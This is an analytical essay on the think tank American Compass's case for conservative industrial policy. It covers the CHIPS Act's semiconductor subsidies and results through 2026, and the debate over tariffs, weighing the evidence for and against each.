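# American Compass's industrial policy and its application to semiconductors and AI

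## The case for a conservative industrial policy, 2020 to 2023

American Compass is a US think tank that makes a conservative case for industrial policy, meaning government use of subsidies, tariffs, finance or rules to change which industries a country has. Oren Cass founded it in 2020. He had worked at the consultancy Bain and, according to The New Republic's *Conservatives Aren’t Serious About Empowering the Working Class*, had advised Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign on domestic policy. In American Compass's *Editor’s Note* of January 2025, Cass put the organisation's staff at ten and its budget at $2 million.

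American Compass exerts its influence through Republican politicians. Soon after the group was founded, The Washington Post reported that it was advising Senator Marco Rubio and others on industrial policy. Rubio, Tom Cotton, Todd Young and J.D. Vance, all senators at the time, spoke at the launch of the group's policy handbook in June 2023, according to Cass's *Founder's Letter*.

These politicians belonged to a party that had favoured tax cuts, deregulation and free trade for forty years. "Market fundamentalism" is American Compass's critical name for the thinking behind that programme, the view that free markets and free trade serve the national interest without government direction. Few of the people it describes would accept the label. Cass's foreword to American Compass's handbook, *Rebuilding American Capitalism* (2023), attributes the view to economists including Glenn Hubbard, who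 chaired George W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers and described the goal of the economic system as "optimizing consumption". That goal gives little reason to care where goods are made, which American Compass considers very important.

### Why production should matter

American Compass's *Industry* concedes that services dominate any rich economy, and that even in a factory town more people probably work in the hospital, schools and restaurants than on the shop floor. But it argues that a region has to sell something to outsiders to buy the vehicles, computers and medicines it does not make, and its people cannot do that by cutting each other's hair. Farms, mines and factories supply most of what regions can sell. They tend to be outside the big cities where finance and technology cluster, and they offer men without college degrees some of the best-paid work open to them. Haircuts are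 a convenient example, though, because software, films and financial services can be sold to outsiders too, and the United States sells more services abroad than it buys.

American Compass also argues that goods-producing industries deliver the most productivity growth, and that this growth pays for the spread of services and for rising wages in them. But *Issues 2024*, its set of briefs for campaigns and journalists, shows output per hour in American manufacturing falling over the decade after 2012. The group attributes the fall to offshoring and weak investment. That may be right, though the figures don't establish the cause, and a sector with falling productivity is not currently raising anyone's wages.

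The defence argument is that industrial capacity takes years to build and is hard to restore once lost, so a country that discovers during a war or pandemic that it cannot make something will not learn to make it in time. The 2020 collections came out in the first months of COVID-19, when newspapers were widely reporting the dependence on foreign medical supplies.

Cass also argues that innovation follows production, a claim that the later argument over semiconductors relies on heavily. American Compass says that attempts to keep research at home while letting factories move abroad have repeatedly failed, because suppliers, skills and eventually laboratories move to where production is. "Where the engineering goes, that's ultimately where the R&D goes," Cass told The Washington Post.

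The government would not need to act on any of this if firms did so themselves. Cass thinks they will not, based on his reading of Adam Smith. On this reading, the "invisible hand" makes private profit serve the nation only when investors find their best returns in domestic production. If they can earn more by moving a factory abroad, writing an app or starting a hedge fund, they will do that, and the nation may be worse off even though every investor has chosen sensibly.

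Foreign subsidies change which domestic investments make sense. In American Compass' *Planning for When the Market Cannot*, Julius Krein, editor of the journal *American Affairs*, explains that when a foreign state subsidises a strategic industry, prices fall and so does the return on investing in that industry at home. Domestic investors rationally leave, and the industry moves to the country that subsidised it. A government that does not intervene has in effect let another government make the choice for it. The *Foreword* to one of American Compass' 2020 collections makes the same point more sharply: "America has an industrial policy, namely off-shoring."

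### What the group proposed

American Compass published the first collection, *Rebooting the American System*, on 4 May 2020, the day the organisation launched. It contains more theory and history than policy. It includes essays by Krein and by Wells King, who aims to show conservatives that industrial policy has American precedent. King writes about the "American System" of Henry Clay, the nineteenth-century senator. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *The American System*, an adaptation of King's essay, describes Clay's programme as a combination of a national bank, protective tariffs, and roads and canals to the frontier.

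The second collection, American Compass' *Moving the Chains* (2020), followed five weeks later and dealt with reshoring, which means bringing production back from abroad. It offered nine strategies by nine authors, and Cass, who wrote on environmental permits, was the only one from American Compass. The others came from universities, business and think tanks of left and right. Rob Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, for example, wanted a tax credit worth 30% of a firm's spending on research, equipment and training above half of its earlier level, as summarised in American Compass' *Nine strategies for retaking global leadership in industry and innovation*. These were the contributors' own proposals, and the 2023 handbook shows which ones American Compass adopted.

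American Compass' *Local Content Requirements* (2023) sets out a local-content rule under which the Departments of Commerce and Defense would list goods critical to national security or to the industrial base. At least half the value of each listed good sold in the United States would have to come from American labour and American-made parts. Manufacturers would decide how to meet the requirement. Senator Josh Hawley and Representative Claudia Tenney had introduced a similar bill in 2021.

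Michael Lind, who made the original case for the rule in an essay for American Compass, preferred it to tariffs and subsidies. A tariff encourages domestic production by making foreign goods more expensive, but does not guarantee it. Subsidies cost public money and can lead to gluts when several countries subsidise the same industry. Lind thought subsidies "should be used with caution", although the organisation's best-known campaign was for the subsidies in the CHIPS Act.

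The handbook also calls for a national development bank. Such banks usually run on "callable capital", money that a government pledges but pays only if the bank cannot meet its debts. The pledge lets the bank borrow cheaply and back long, risky or low-return projects that private lenders avoid. American Compass estimates that $100 billion of callable capital could draw in $1.5 trillion of private funds within a few years, the same fifteenfold multiple it reports for the European Investment Bank's "Juncker Plan". The ratio of private to public money does not show how much of the private money would have gone into the same projects anyway, so the $1.5 trillion is better read as a ceiling on the additional investment.

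Under a smaller proposal, the government would match competing firms' contributions to shared early-stage research, provided the resulting patents and production stay in the country. The handbook also calls for repealing the National Environmental Policy Act, the 1970 law that requires environmental reviews of projects needing federal permits or money.

### The free-market reply

Comparative advantage is the principle that countries gain by specialising in what they make at the lowest relative cost and trading for the rest. David Ricardo's 1817 example shows why economists still find it hard to give up. In Portugal, a quantity of wine takes the labour of 80 people for a year and a quantity of cloth takes 90. In England, the same wine takes 120 people and the cloth 100. Portugal needs less labour for both, but both countries gain if they trade Portuguese wine for English cloth. Portugal gets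 the cloth for the labour of 80 people instead of 90, and England gets the wine for the labour of 100 instead of 120. A tariff that stops this trade makes both countries poorer.

Cass does not dispute the arithmetic, but argues in the Law & Liberty essay *Free Trade's Origin Myth* (2024) that it leaves out the strategic value of some products. In Cass's view, it matters little whether a country is good at making wine or cloth, but a nation may reasonably put "its finger on the scale" to become good at making strategic products. Cass also points to results. Econbrowser's *When Econ 101 Isn't Enough* (2024) quotes Cass saying that, under the theory, America was supposed to lose textiles and gain computer chips, but the country's trade in advanced technology products went from a $60 billion surplus in 1992 to a deficit of about $190 billion in 2020.

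The trade figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it records goods where they cross a border. A chip designed in California and made in Taiwan therefore counts as an import. The strategic point is stronger, because Ricardo's example takes each country's costs as fixed and does not cover what happens if a supplier stops selling. Economists have long allowed an exception to free trade for defence, and the dispute is over how many goods it covers and who decides.

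Econlib's reply to the same essay took up the second question by asking who would choose which industries to favour. Officials would choose, rather than the nation as a whole, and free-market writers doubt both their knowledge and their independence. To choose well, officials would have to know which sectors will have a lasting cost advantage, which grow cheaper with scale, and which pass useful knowledge to neighbouring sectors. Friedrich Hayek argued that nobody holds such information in one place, and that prices combine the small pieces of knowledge held by millions of people.

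Krein answers that successful governments never had this knowledge either. Nobody could have found a comparative advantage in Taiwanese semiconductors before Taiwan's government more or less created the industry. Krein also disputes Hayek's example of tin, whose users need only see the price rise and need not know why. The price is enough for allocating existing tin, but someone deciding whether to open a mine needs to know why it rose, since a strike, an exhausted deposit and a foreign export ban call for different investments. This is a good point against the idea that prices alone suffice, but it does not show that officials would judge the causes better than mining companies, which have their own money at stake.

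The most direct attack on the handbook was Jonathan Nicastro's *Undermining American Capitalism*, published in *National Review* in June 2023. Nicastro (2023) argues that manufacturing employs a smaller share of Americans because factories need fewer people than they did fifty years ago, and that this happens in every country that grows rich. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute had told a House committee much the same, noting that manufacturing's share had fallen even in Germany and Japan, which have active industrial policies and trade surpluses (Lincicome 2021). This suggests that American neglect doesn't explain the whole decline, though neglect may have made it worse.

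On innovation, Nicastro cites American research spending of $668 billion, 28% of the world total, and a 2020 report on the market for "fabless" chip firms, which design chips but leave manufacturing to others. American companies had over 60% of that market and China had less than 20%. The fabless figures are probably the best evidence against the claim that research moves to where the manufacturing is, because chip design stayed in America for decades after much of the fabrication had left. But they only partly answer the claim, because knowing how to manufacture the most advanced chips also comes from research, and that knowledge did build up in Taiwan.

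Nicastro is less convincing in arguing that the local-content rule would push buyers towards imports by making American goods more expensive. The version in American Compass's brief covers every listed product sold in the United States, so imports with too little American content could not be sold there. The higher costs would still fall on American consumers, and on American exporters competing in markets without such a rule.

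The objection that American Compass handles worst is capture, the tendency of favoured firms to bend a policy to their own benefit. Nicastro expects established companies to lobby for a place on the critical list and use it against competitors. He offers as a warning the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between American ports for American-built ships and, by his account, has weakened the shipbuilding it was meant to preserve. American Compass had anticipated the objection in a brief published four months before the critique, arguing that special interests already shape the trade agreements that encourage offshoring, and that policy should at least aim at the right goal. That may be true, but it gives no reason to expect the new lobbying to do less harm than the old. Lind even counts it as an advantage that the industries that benefit will defend the rule against repeal, but their defence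 would also make a mistaken list very hard to correct.

Nicastro calls the development bank an invitation to moral hazard, in which people take bad risks because others bear the loss. The handbook replies that taxpayers could never owe more than the callable capital and would most likely pay nothing. Yet it also describes the debt of such banks as tax-advantaged and implicitly guaranteed by the government. The tax advantage costs revenue from the start, and the implicit guarantee has no stated limit.

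### What studies of industrial policy have found

Both sides appeal to East Asia. Krein credits South Korea's government for the country's chip, shipbuilding and car industries. Cafe Hayek's *An Open Letter to Julius Krein* (2020) calls that a fallacy, since an industry that succeeds under a policy may not have succeeded because of it. Miron's *Industrial Policies* lists other possible causes, such as high savings, stable macroeconomic policy and openness to foreign technology.

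Economists have since found ways to separate these causes. Nathan Lane, in *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025), studied South Korea's drive to promote heavy and chemical industry from 1973 to 1979. High savings and stable policy affected all Korean manufacturers, but the drive favoured only some, so Lane compared the targeted industries with the rest before, during and after it. The targeted industries grew faster and became more competitive abroad, their customers in other industries also gained, and the effects lasted after the drive ended. Jaedo Choi and Andrei Levchenko, in *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (2021), followed individual firms through the same drive and found that 30 years after the subsidies stopped, subsidised firms were still larger than those that had never received them.

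The evidence from China's shipbuilding programme is less favourable. In *China's Industrial Policy* (2019), Panle Jia Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Bin Zahur used data on shipyards worldwide to model how the industry would have developed without the support it received between 2006 and 2013. They estimate that the support raised China's share of the world market by more than 40%, and that about 70% of the expansion took business from shipyards in other countries. The support also drew in many inefficient yards, left capacity idle and earned a low return.

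So the strongest free-market claim, that governments cannot change which industries a country has, looks wrong. It is harder to tell whether the country gains overall, since a favoured industry may grow by drawing workers and capital from others. The Korean evidence also comes from a poor country catching up under an authoritarian government, a very different situation from that of an American Congress trying to regain a lead in the most advanced manufacturing.

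### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built to train and run AI models. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD lead in design. Fabrication, the printing of circuits on silicon, takes place in factories called fabs. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes chips other firms design, produces most of the world's advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan but increasingly in Arizona. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that feed it data quickly, which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from the American company Micron, whose memory plants are largely in Asia. Most packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit, also takes place in Taiwan. Chipmaking equipment comes chiefly from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet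 lithography machines that print the finest circuits. China has companies at every stage, including Huawei in design and SMIC in fabrication, but they trail the leaders in the most advanced chips.

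## The campaign for the CHIPS Act and its results, 2021 to 2026

American Compass's *A Guide to the Semiconductor Industry* (2021) applied the group's general argument to chips. The US share of the world's chipmaking capacity had fallen by two-thirds since 1990, moving the country from first place to fifth, behind Taiwan, South Korea, China and Japan. A country's share can fall while its output grows, if other countries build faster, so the decline does not mean that two-thirds of American fabs had closed. The loss of the most advanced production was more serious. The guide quoted a warning issued a month earlier by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, that the country was "almost entirely reliant on foreign sources" for the cutting-edge chips that run AI.

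### The case for a subsidy

American Compass reported that an advanced fab costs 30 to 60% more to own over ten years in the United States than abroad, and attributed the "vast majority" of the gap to foreign governments' support. The case for an American subsidy rests on this gap. Suppose a fab costs $10 billion in the United States and $7 billion abroad, which makes the American fab about 43% more expensive. A company that chooses on cost will build abroad unless somebody covers the $3 billion difference. A 25% tax credit would cover $2.5 billion, and a grant could cover the remaining $500 million. The example is simplified, since some of the real gap comes from running costs, which a credit for buildings and equipment doesn't cover.

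"Vast majority" was probably too strong. ITIF's *The CHIPS Program Office Needs to Think Like Economic Developers, Not Bankers* (2024) cites the Boston Consulting Group's finding that foreign incentives account for 40 to 70% of the gap. In the example, that is $1.2 to $2.1 billion of the $3 billion. The company needs the full $3 billion whatever the cause, but the cause affects how long taxpayers will have to pay. If foreign governments stopped subsidising fabs, that part of the gap would close, but any other cost disadvantage would remain.

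American Compass also argued that chip factories are worth more than most other factories. Manufacturing accounts for 45% of the value added in semiconductors, compared with 4% in sneakers. But value added includes the money that pays for a fab's expensive machines, so a large share of it does not guarantee a large profit.

The subsidy explanation accounts less well for Intel's decline. Intel had led chip production for five decades, then got stuck on one generation of its manufacturing process in the 2010s while TSMC overtook it. TSMC began to invest more than Intel in the middle of that decade. Intel had historically been more profitable, but it consistently spent more than TSMC on dividends and share buybacks, and it raised these payouts as it fell further behind. If Krein is right about foreign subsidies, low returns on American fabs may have made the payouts sensible. But Taiwanese subsidies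 did not cause Intel's engineering trouble, and a company that prefers to pay out its own cash may also pay out the cash that a subsidy frees up.

### The argument with The Wall Street Journal

The Senate voted 96 to 4 in 2020 for a programme of chip incentives and passed a bill to fund them in June 2021, but Congress was still debating the money in July 2022. The bill then before the Senate offered $52.2 billion in grants and a tax credit with an estimated cost of $24 billion over five years. The Wall Street Journal editorial *Congress Goes All in for Computer Chip Subsidies* (2022) called this corporate welfare for "highly profitable companies that don't need the help". Cass (2022) replied the same day in *Pass the CHIPS, Please*.

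Cass answered that the recipients' profits were irrelevant, because the subsidy was meant to change where they invested. The Journal's editors had accepted the same reasoning for corporate tax cuts, which also go to profitable companies. Cass was right about this, but his argument holds only if the companies would otherwise have built elsewhere. The editors thought many would have built in the United States anyway, and pointed to $80 billion of American investment that chipmakers had already announced. Cass said much of that investment depended on the bill. Intel had warned that its $20 billion Ohio project depended on it, and a Taiwanese official said TSMC had started in Arizona because it trusted Congress to pass the Act. But companies seeking a subsidy have an incentive to say such things, so their statements alone do not show that the subsidy changed where they built.

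The editors also warned of a glut, because the pandemic shortage was easing and chipmakers everywhere were expanding. Memory makers did go through a bust in the following months. But after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, demand for AI chips far exceeded everyone's forecasts, including those of the officials running the subsidy programme.

Cass and the editors also disagreed about Sematech, a research consortium that the government and chipmakers funded jointly from the late 1980s, when Japanese firms were taking the market. The editors quoted T.J. Rodgers, a former chip executive, who considered it "obsolescent when it opened". Cass pointed out that Rodgers's evidence was a round of layoffs in 2002, about 15 years after Sematech opened and during an industry-wide slump. A National Academy of Sciences report found that most of the industry credited Sematech with "some role" in its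 recovery, and that member companies paid in more after federal money ended in 1996 than before. Cass had the stronger argument, but the Reagan administration was also fighting Japanese competition through trade policy, which makes Sematech's own contribution hard to isolate. Sematech also paid for shared research, while most of the money in the 2022 bill was for factories.

Republicans in Congress used both pieces. Representative Michael McCaul's office reposted Cass's reply, and the House Ways and Means Committee's *For the Same Cost as CHIPS Tax Subsidies* (2022) promoted the editorial. After the Senate passed the bill, American Compass (2022) called its analysis "highly influential". The repost shows that the group's work circulated, but not that it changed any votes.

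### Guardrails

The fiercest Republican objection was that the bill intervened too little. Its guardrails barred subsidised chip firms from adding advanced capacity in China. Intel and others lobbied to loosen them, and Senate Democrats agreed to changes. In a Financial Times column that American Compass republished, Cass described the resulting Republican anger as a break with the party's habit of siding with large corporations.

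Cass wanted strong guardrails but thought Congress was wrong to attach them to the subsidies. If only subsidised firms face limits on investing in China, a firm that builds in America has less freedom than one that refuses to, and the subsidy is worth less to the firms it is supposed to attract. Cass would have used a separate law to restrict every American chip company's investment in China.

Supporters of strict conditions argued that, because money is fungible, a grant for Ohio would free Intel's own cash for China. Cass denied this, reasoning that the grant only offsets the extra cost of building in America. His reasoning holds only if the company would not have built without the grant; otherwise, the grant does free up cash, as the supporters argued.

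### Does innovation follow production?

If research and design eventually follow factories abroad, a country that loses its fabs loses far more than manufacturing. As evidence that they do, American Compass noted in 2021 that China had overtaken the United States in its share of venture investment in chip companies. But China's government was also spending heavily to create such companies, so investors may have been following that spending more than the fabs.

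Nicastro's figures for fabless chip firms were already evidence against the claim. The Journal's editors also cited equipment, crediting the United States in 2022 with 50% of chipmaking equipment and 52% of chip design after its share of fabrication had declined for three decades.

Manufacturing research is a better case for Cass because it did build up in Taiwan, but it has not followed the fabs that moved. Mike Schmidt, the first director of the Commerce Department office that awarded the grants, said in the Lawfare podcast *Mike Schmidt Talks CHIPS and U.S. Industrial Policy* (Harrell, Schmidt and Patja, 2026) that TSMC still does its core process research in Taiwan. Samsung promised to do some research in the United States, its first outside South Korea, but as a condition of its award. It is early to judge, because TSMC's first Arizona fab has been in volume production for only two years.

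Schmidt's account also contains an example of production following design. TSMC put its leading-edge foreign fabs in the United States, near Apple, Nvidia and AMD, and its older technologies in Japan and Germany, near the industrial companies that buy them.

### What the government paid for

President Biden signed the CHIPS Act on 9 August 2022. It provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives, about $11 billion for research, and a 25% tax credit for investment in factories that make chips or chipmaking equipment. The Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion, plus $5.5 billion in loans, for 40 projects by January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). About 59% of the award money was for leading-edge logic chips, the most advanced processors, and 20% was for leading-edge memory.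 Intel's award was up to $7.9 billion, TSMC's $6.6 billion plus $5 billion in loans, Micron's $6.2 billion, and Samsung's $4.7 billion.

Schmidt's office tried to pay each company just enough to make an American plant worthwhile. It sized each grant to cover the difference between the project's estimated return and the return the company required. In Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?*, Schmidt and two colleagues recounted that the leading-edge companies asked for about $70 billion and got about $25 billion. One of the colleagues, chief investment officer Todd Fisher, estimated that the office contributed 5 to 15% of the total money. For the $10 billion fab in the earlier example, that would mean a grant of $0.5 to $1.5 billion on top of a $2.5 billion credit. The total of $3 to $4 billion matches or slightly exceeds the cost gap.

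In 2025 Congress raised the credit to 35%. For the same fab, that is worth $3.5 billion, more than the whole gap even without a grant. The credit has no fixed budget, so its cost depends on how much companies build. Every $100 billion of qualifying investment now costs the Treasury $35 billion, more than the original five-year estimate for the entire credit.

### Comparing the Act with the 2017 tax cuts

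Opponents of the Act had asked why Congress did not simply cut taxes for everyone. Chris Griswold, American Compass's policy director, addressed this question in "Chipping Away", a 2024 American Compass essay marking the Act's second anniversary, by comparing investment after the CHIPS Act with investment in the two years after the 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act. TSMC had promised $65 billion over ten years, or $6.5 billion a year. Spending by all foreign companies on new and expanded American businesses averaged about the same amount a year after the tax cuts ($9.1 billion in 2018 and $4.0 billion in 2019).

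The comparison is striking but weak. It compares money promised with money spent, uses foreign investment to judge a tax law that applied mostly to American companies, and picks the CHIPS Act's largest beneficiary to represent the other side. TSMC had also announced the first $12 billion of its plan in 2020, two years before the Act, although it expected federal support. Griswold's claim that the tax cuts accomplished nothing rests on separate evidence, revised data on the measures that the tax cuts' architects had chosen.

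Both laws cut companies' taxes, and Schmidt calls the tax credit the foundation of the CHIPS programme. But a company had to build a chip plant to get the CHIPS credit, while the 2017 cut in the corporate rate rewarded profits from any source. Griswold is persuasive on the narrower point that a government that wants fabs will get more for its money by paying for them.

### What slowed the programme down

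The Biden administration asked applicants for plans on childcare, hiring from disadvantaged groups and much else. The journalist Ezra Klein called this habit "everything bagel liberalism", and some Republicans claimed that diversity rules had made the Act fail. Griswold thought they exaggerated, since Commerce had by then committed most of the grant money. He worried more that a programme with one party's social goals attached would lose the other party's support. Schmidt recalled spending hundreds of hours negotiating with companies and perhaps 30 minutes on childcare.

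According to Schmidt and Fisher, most of the time went to money and contracts, and sometimes to older federal laws. The Davis-Bacon Act of 1931 requires local prevailing wages on federally funded construction, so a company that took a grant for a half-built fab might have to trace 20,000 workers who had already left the site and check what each had earned. The office also had to follow ordinary purchasing rules. One executive presented an investment bank's analysis of why the government's offer was too low while the office was still waiting for permission to hire its own bank.

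Griswold had identified environmental reviews and a lack of skilled workers as the obstacles most likely to recur, and wanted Congress to exempt the projects from the reviews and allow temporary visas for specialists. Congress exempted many of the projects later in 2024, but the exemption did not cover Micron's plan to fill more than 200 acres of wetland in New York.

In January 2026, Cass interviewed Schmidt for the American Compass podcast episode *How to Rebuild American Industry with Mike Schmidt*. Schmidt has drawn several lessons from the programme in interviews. One is to begin with what the market is failing to do. TSMC and Samsung could borrow easily, so loans achieved little, but they had no reason to accept higher American costs until grants and credits gave them one. Another lesson concerns customers such as Apple and Nvidia, which the office could only urge to buy American-made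 chips because Congress had given it no way to reward them for doing so.

Schmidt and Griswold both want a permanent institution, but differ on how much discretion it should have. Griswold proposes a development bank that could move between industries without waiting for new legislation, because the first chip grant came more than four years after the first bill. Schmidt would have Congress name the industries, because a clear mandate from both parties helped the programme survive a change of president. In ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* (2026), Schmidt recommends simple tax credits as the default, since officials who can choose among companies can also favour friends. Fisher sees more value in letting officials choose, having used that power to make companies add fabs and packaging plants they had not planned. But Fisher doubts that a permanent body could keep attracting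 talented people from industry.

### Plants and delays in late 2026

The first results are in Arizona. TSMC's first fab there has achieved yields (the proportion of chips that work) comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. It also contributes to TSMC's profits, as Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. It is supplying Apple alone with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). TSMC broke ground on a fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), but has given no production date. The 35% credit covers only projects that start construction before 31 December, which may have influenced the timing.

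Other projects have slipped by years, mostly for reasons that the Congressional Research Service has collected.

| Plant | Earlier target | Position in late 2026 | Reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first fab | 2024 | In volume production since late 2024 | TSMC had warned of a delay to 2025 for lack of skilled installers |
| TSMC, Arizona, second fab | 2026 | Due in the second half of 2027 | Slipped to 2028, partly over uncertain funding; AI demand then brought it forward |
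| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | Due in 2030 | Intel's business needs and market demand |
| Micron, New York, first fab | 2028 | Due in the third quarter of 2030 | Labour and supply shortages; environmental review |
| Amkor, Arizona (packaging) | 2027 | Due in 2028 | Larger project on a new site, after local objections |

Because of the delay at Amkor, AI processors made in Arizona may still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Schmidt's office pressed for American packaging plants to avoid this. Twelve companies with preliminary agreements from the Biden years still had no final award in June 2026. Commerce has meanwhile turned to newer technologies, offering seven companies $874 million in July for work that includes AI memory, optical data links and equipment for stacking chips, according to *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026).

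Officials and industry groups expected the United States to make about 20% of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030, or 28% by 2032, up from none in 2022. Intel's Ohio plant is now not due until 2030, so these forecasts depend heavily on TSMC.

### Costs, jobs and credit

Critics see poor value in the same record. AP reported that the Peterson Institute for International Economics expected the Act to raise chip production sharply, but at a cost of about $185,000 a year for each job created, twice the average semiconductor salary. That cost would be damning for a jobs programme, but it is less relevant here because the Act was meant to secure supply. The Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise* cites GlobalFoundries, which announced $500 million in share buybacks after winning an award of up to $1.5 billion, and Intel, which laid off 15,000 people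 in 2024. Griswold had dismissed the Intel criticism, noting that opponents first objected to subsidising chipmakers because they were thriving and then because one was struggling. Intel's troubles also predate the Act. The buybacks are harder to dismiss, since they suggest that GlobalFoundries had cash to spare.

*Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether companies were paid for what they would have done anyway. It compares counties with and without chip plants and estimates that the Act created about 15,000 to 16,000 jobs in the chip industry and 15,000 to 30,000 in related industries. Hiring picked up from June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill, so companies seem to have acted because they expected subsidies. However, the evidence on total employment in those counties is mixed, and NBER's *Job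 Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* shows employment falling from above 200,000 in 2024 to about 190,000 by early 2025. The Act probably changed what companies did, though the 2026 study measures hiring better than the long-term location of fabs.

Schmidt argues that the AI boom made a worldwide wave of fab construction inevitable and that the Act brought much of it to America. All five companies that make leading-edge chips are now building there, and no other country has more than two of them. Schmidt is judging his own programme, but the timing supports his argument up to 2024, by which point TSMC had committed $65 billion.

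The growth since then is harder to credit to the grants. TSMC's pledge reached $265 billion in July 2026 without any increase in its grant, although the larger tax credit must have helped. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the latest increase to a trade deal with Taiwan. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said the company was speeding up the second fab because of customer demand, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). President Trump told Congress in March 2025 to "get rid of" the Act, arguing that tariffs would bring chipmakers to America more effectively than grants.

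## Tariffs and government shareholdings in chipmakers, 2025 and 2026

American Compass wanted tariffs before Trump returned to office. Its 2023 handbook, as Econbrowser quotes it, proposed a 10% duty on all imports. The rate would rise by five percentage points after every year with a trade deficit and fall by five after a year of balance or surplus. The United States has run deficits since the 1970s. If they continued, the rate would reach 60% after ten years.

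### The argument for a tariff

In *Trump's Most Misunderstood Policy Proposal*, Cass compares tariffs to charges on pollution. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river does not pay for the damage downstream, so economists recommend charging him for it. They call a cost that falls on people outside the transaction an externality. Cass argues that import prices also leave out such a cost. A company that closes a factory in Ohio and moves the work to China counts its own savings but ignores the harm to the country of making less at home. A tariff adds some of the cost of that harm to the price.

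Donald Boudreaux, an economist at George Mason University, argued that there was nothing to correct, because prices and wages already reflect the value of producing in America. Cass answered in an essay for American Compass that no market signal rewards a company for considering the industrial base. Dominic Pino of *National Review* complained that Cass does not trust people to make their own economic decisions. Cass agreed that he does not on national security, since nobody expects citizens to pool their money to buy an aircraft carrier. Cass has the stronger argument, because economists would have had no reason to make an exception to free trade for defence if prices already captured the value of a secure supply.

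It is harder to determine how large the externality is and which goods produce it. Talking to Jon Bateman in the podcast episode *Oren Cass* (Bateman and Cass, 2026), Cass criticised a remark attributed to Michael Boskin, an adviser to the first President Bush: "computer chips, potato chips, what's the difference?" Yet a uniform global tariff taxes both at the same rate. A subsidy for making computer chips would also secure the benefit more directly, because a tariff raises chip prices for every user, including other American manufacturers. The tariff does bring in revenue, which Cass counts in its favour, while the subsidy costs money.

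Cass's second argument is about where foreign companies build. If they expect a barrier to last, they can avoid it by producing inside it.

### The quota on Japanese cars

American Compass's main evidence for this is *The cap on cars from Japan, the rescue of Detroit*, by Wells King and Dan Vaughn. By 1980 Japanese companies had 21% of the American car market, and Detroit's three big carmakers lost $6.2 billion that year. President Reagan, backed by the threat of a formal quota, persuaded Japan to limit its exports to 1.68 million cars a year from 1981. The limit applied only to cars shipped from Japan, so Japanese companies could sell more by building cars in America.

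No Japanese company assembled cars in the United States in 1980, but within a decade all seven major ones did. King and Vaughn credit the quota with eight assembly plants, more than 300 other production facilities and over 100,000 jobs. They estimate that it raised prices by an average of 8% and cost American consumers $5.1 billion.

In the Cato Institute's *Rewriting Protectionist History*, Lincicome disputed both the cost estimate and the credit given to the import limit. The $5.1 billion covers only Japanese cars, but American and European carmakers also raised their prices once they faced less competition. One study he cites put the cost at up to $6 billion in 1984 alone. Much of the money went to Japan as quota rents, the extra money sellers collect when a quota makes their product scarce. By another estimate, ending the limit in 1984 would have produced a gain of $10 billion, $8 billion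 of it from rents that Japanese carmakers were collecting. They could spend those rents on better and larger models that competed more directly with Detroit's. Detroit improved its quality during the 1980s, but the Japanese lead was still growing at the end of the decade.

Lincicome points out that Honda announced its Ohio factory in 1980, before the quota, and that foreign carmakers have opened about a dozen US factories since 1992. Costs were also moving in America's favour. One analyst estimated that by late 1989 a Japanese company could build a car in the United States for $200 less than it cost to build one in Japan and ship it over.

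Lincicome concedes that the quota probably accelerated Japanese investment in the mid-1980s, which seems about right. Seven companies are unlikely to have all arrived within ten years for reasons unrelated to the quota, but the change in costs would have brought some of them anyway, so the quota was not responsible for all 100,000 jobs. In *Ronald Reagan Was No Protectionist*, Solon stresses Reagan's reluctance in arguing against Cass. That reluctance matters to the argument over Reagan's legacy but not to the one over the quota's effects.

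The lesson applies imperfectly to chips because an exporter can pay a tariff and keep selling, but cannot pay to exceed a quota. Chips are also light for their value, so a fab gains far less than a car plant from being near its customers.

### American Compass on the tariffs of 2025

On 2 April 2025, which he called "Liberation Day", Trump announced tariffs on nearly all imports. Cass welcomed them as the end of the "disastrous" era of the World Trade Organization (Reason, 2025). But he had warned, in remarks republished by American Compass, that uncertainty could cost far more than the tariffs, since car and steel companies will not expand without some idea of the long-term outlook.

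Cass later said in The Blaze's *Oren Cass on the end of the free ride* that American Compass had been "quite critical" of the first tariff moves because they were too fast and too changeable. He wanted high, permanent tariffs on China, phased in to 50 or 60%, because a company thinking of leaving China cares about the rate in two years, and a jump to over 100% overnight gives it no time to move. In The Washington Post's *A leading voice of the new right makes the case for tariffs*, Cass supported shock tactics but warned against alienating allies needlessly. He also asked Congress to write the 10% global tariff into law, which would have made it harder for a president to change.

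Congress had not acted by the tariffs' first anniversary. According to FREOPP, a free-market think tank, the Supreme Court had by then ruled that the emergency-powers law Trump used did not authorise the tariffs, and the administration was preparing refunds. Companies that had treated the tariffs as temporary were partly right.

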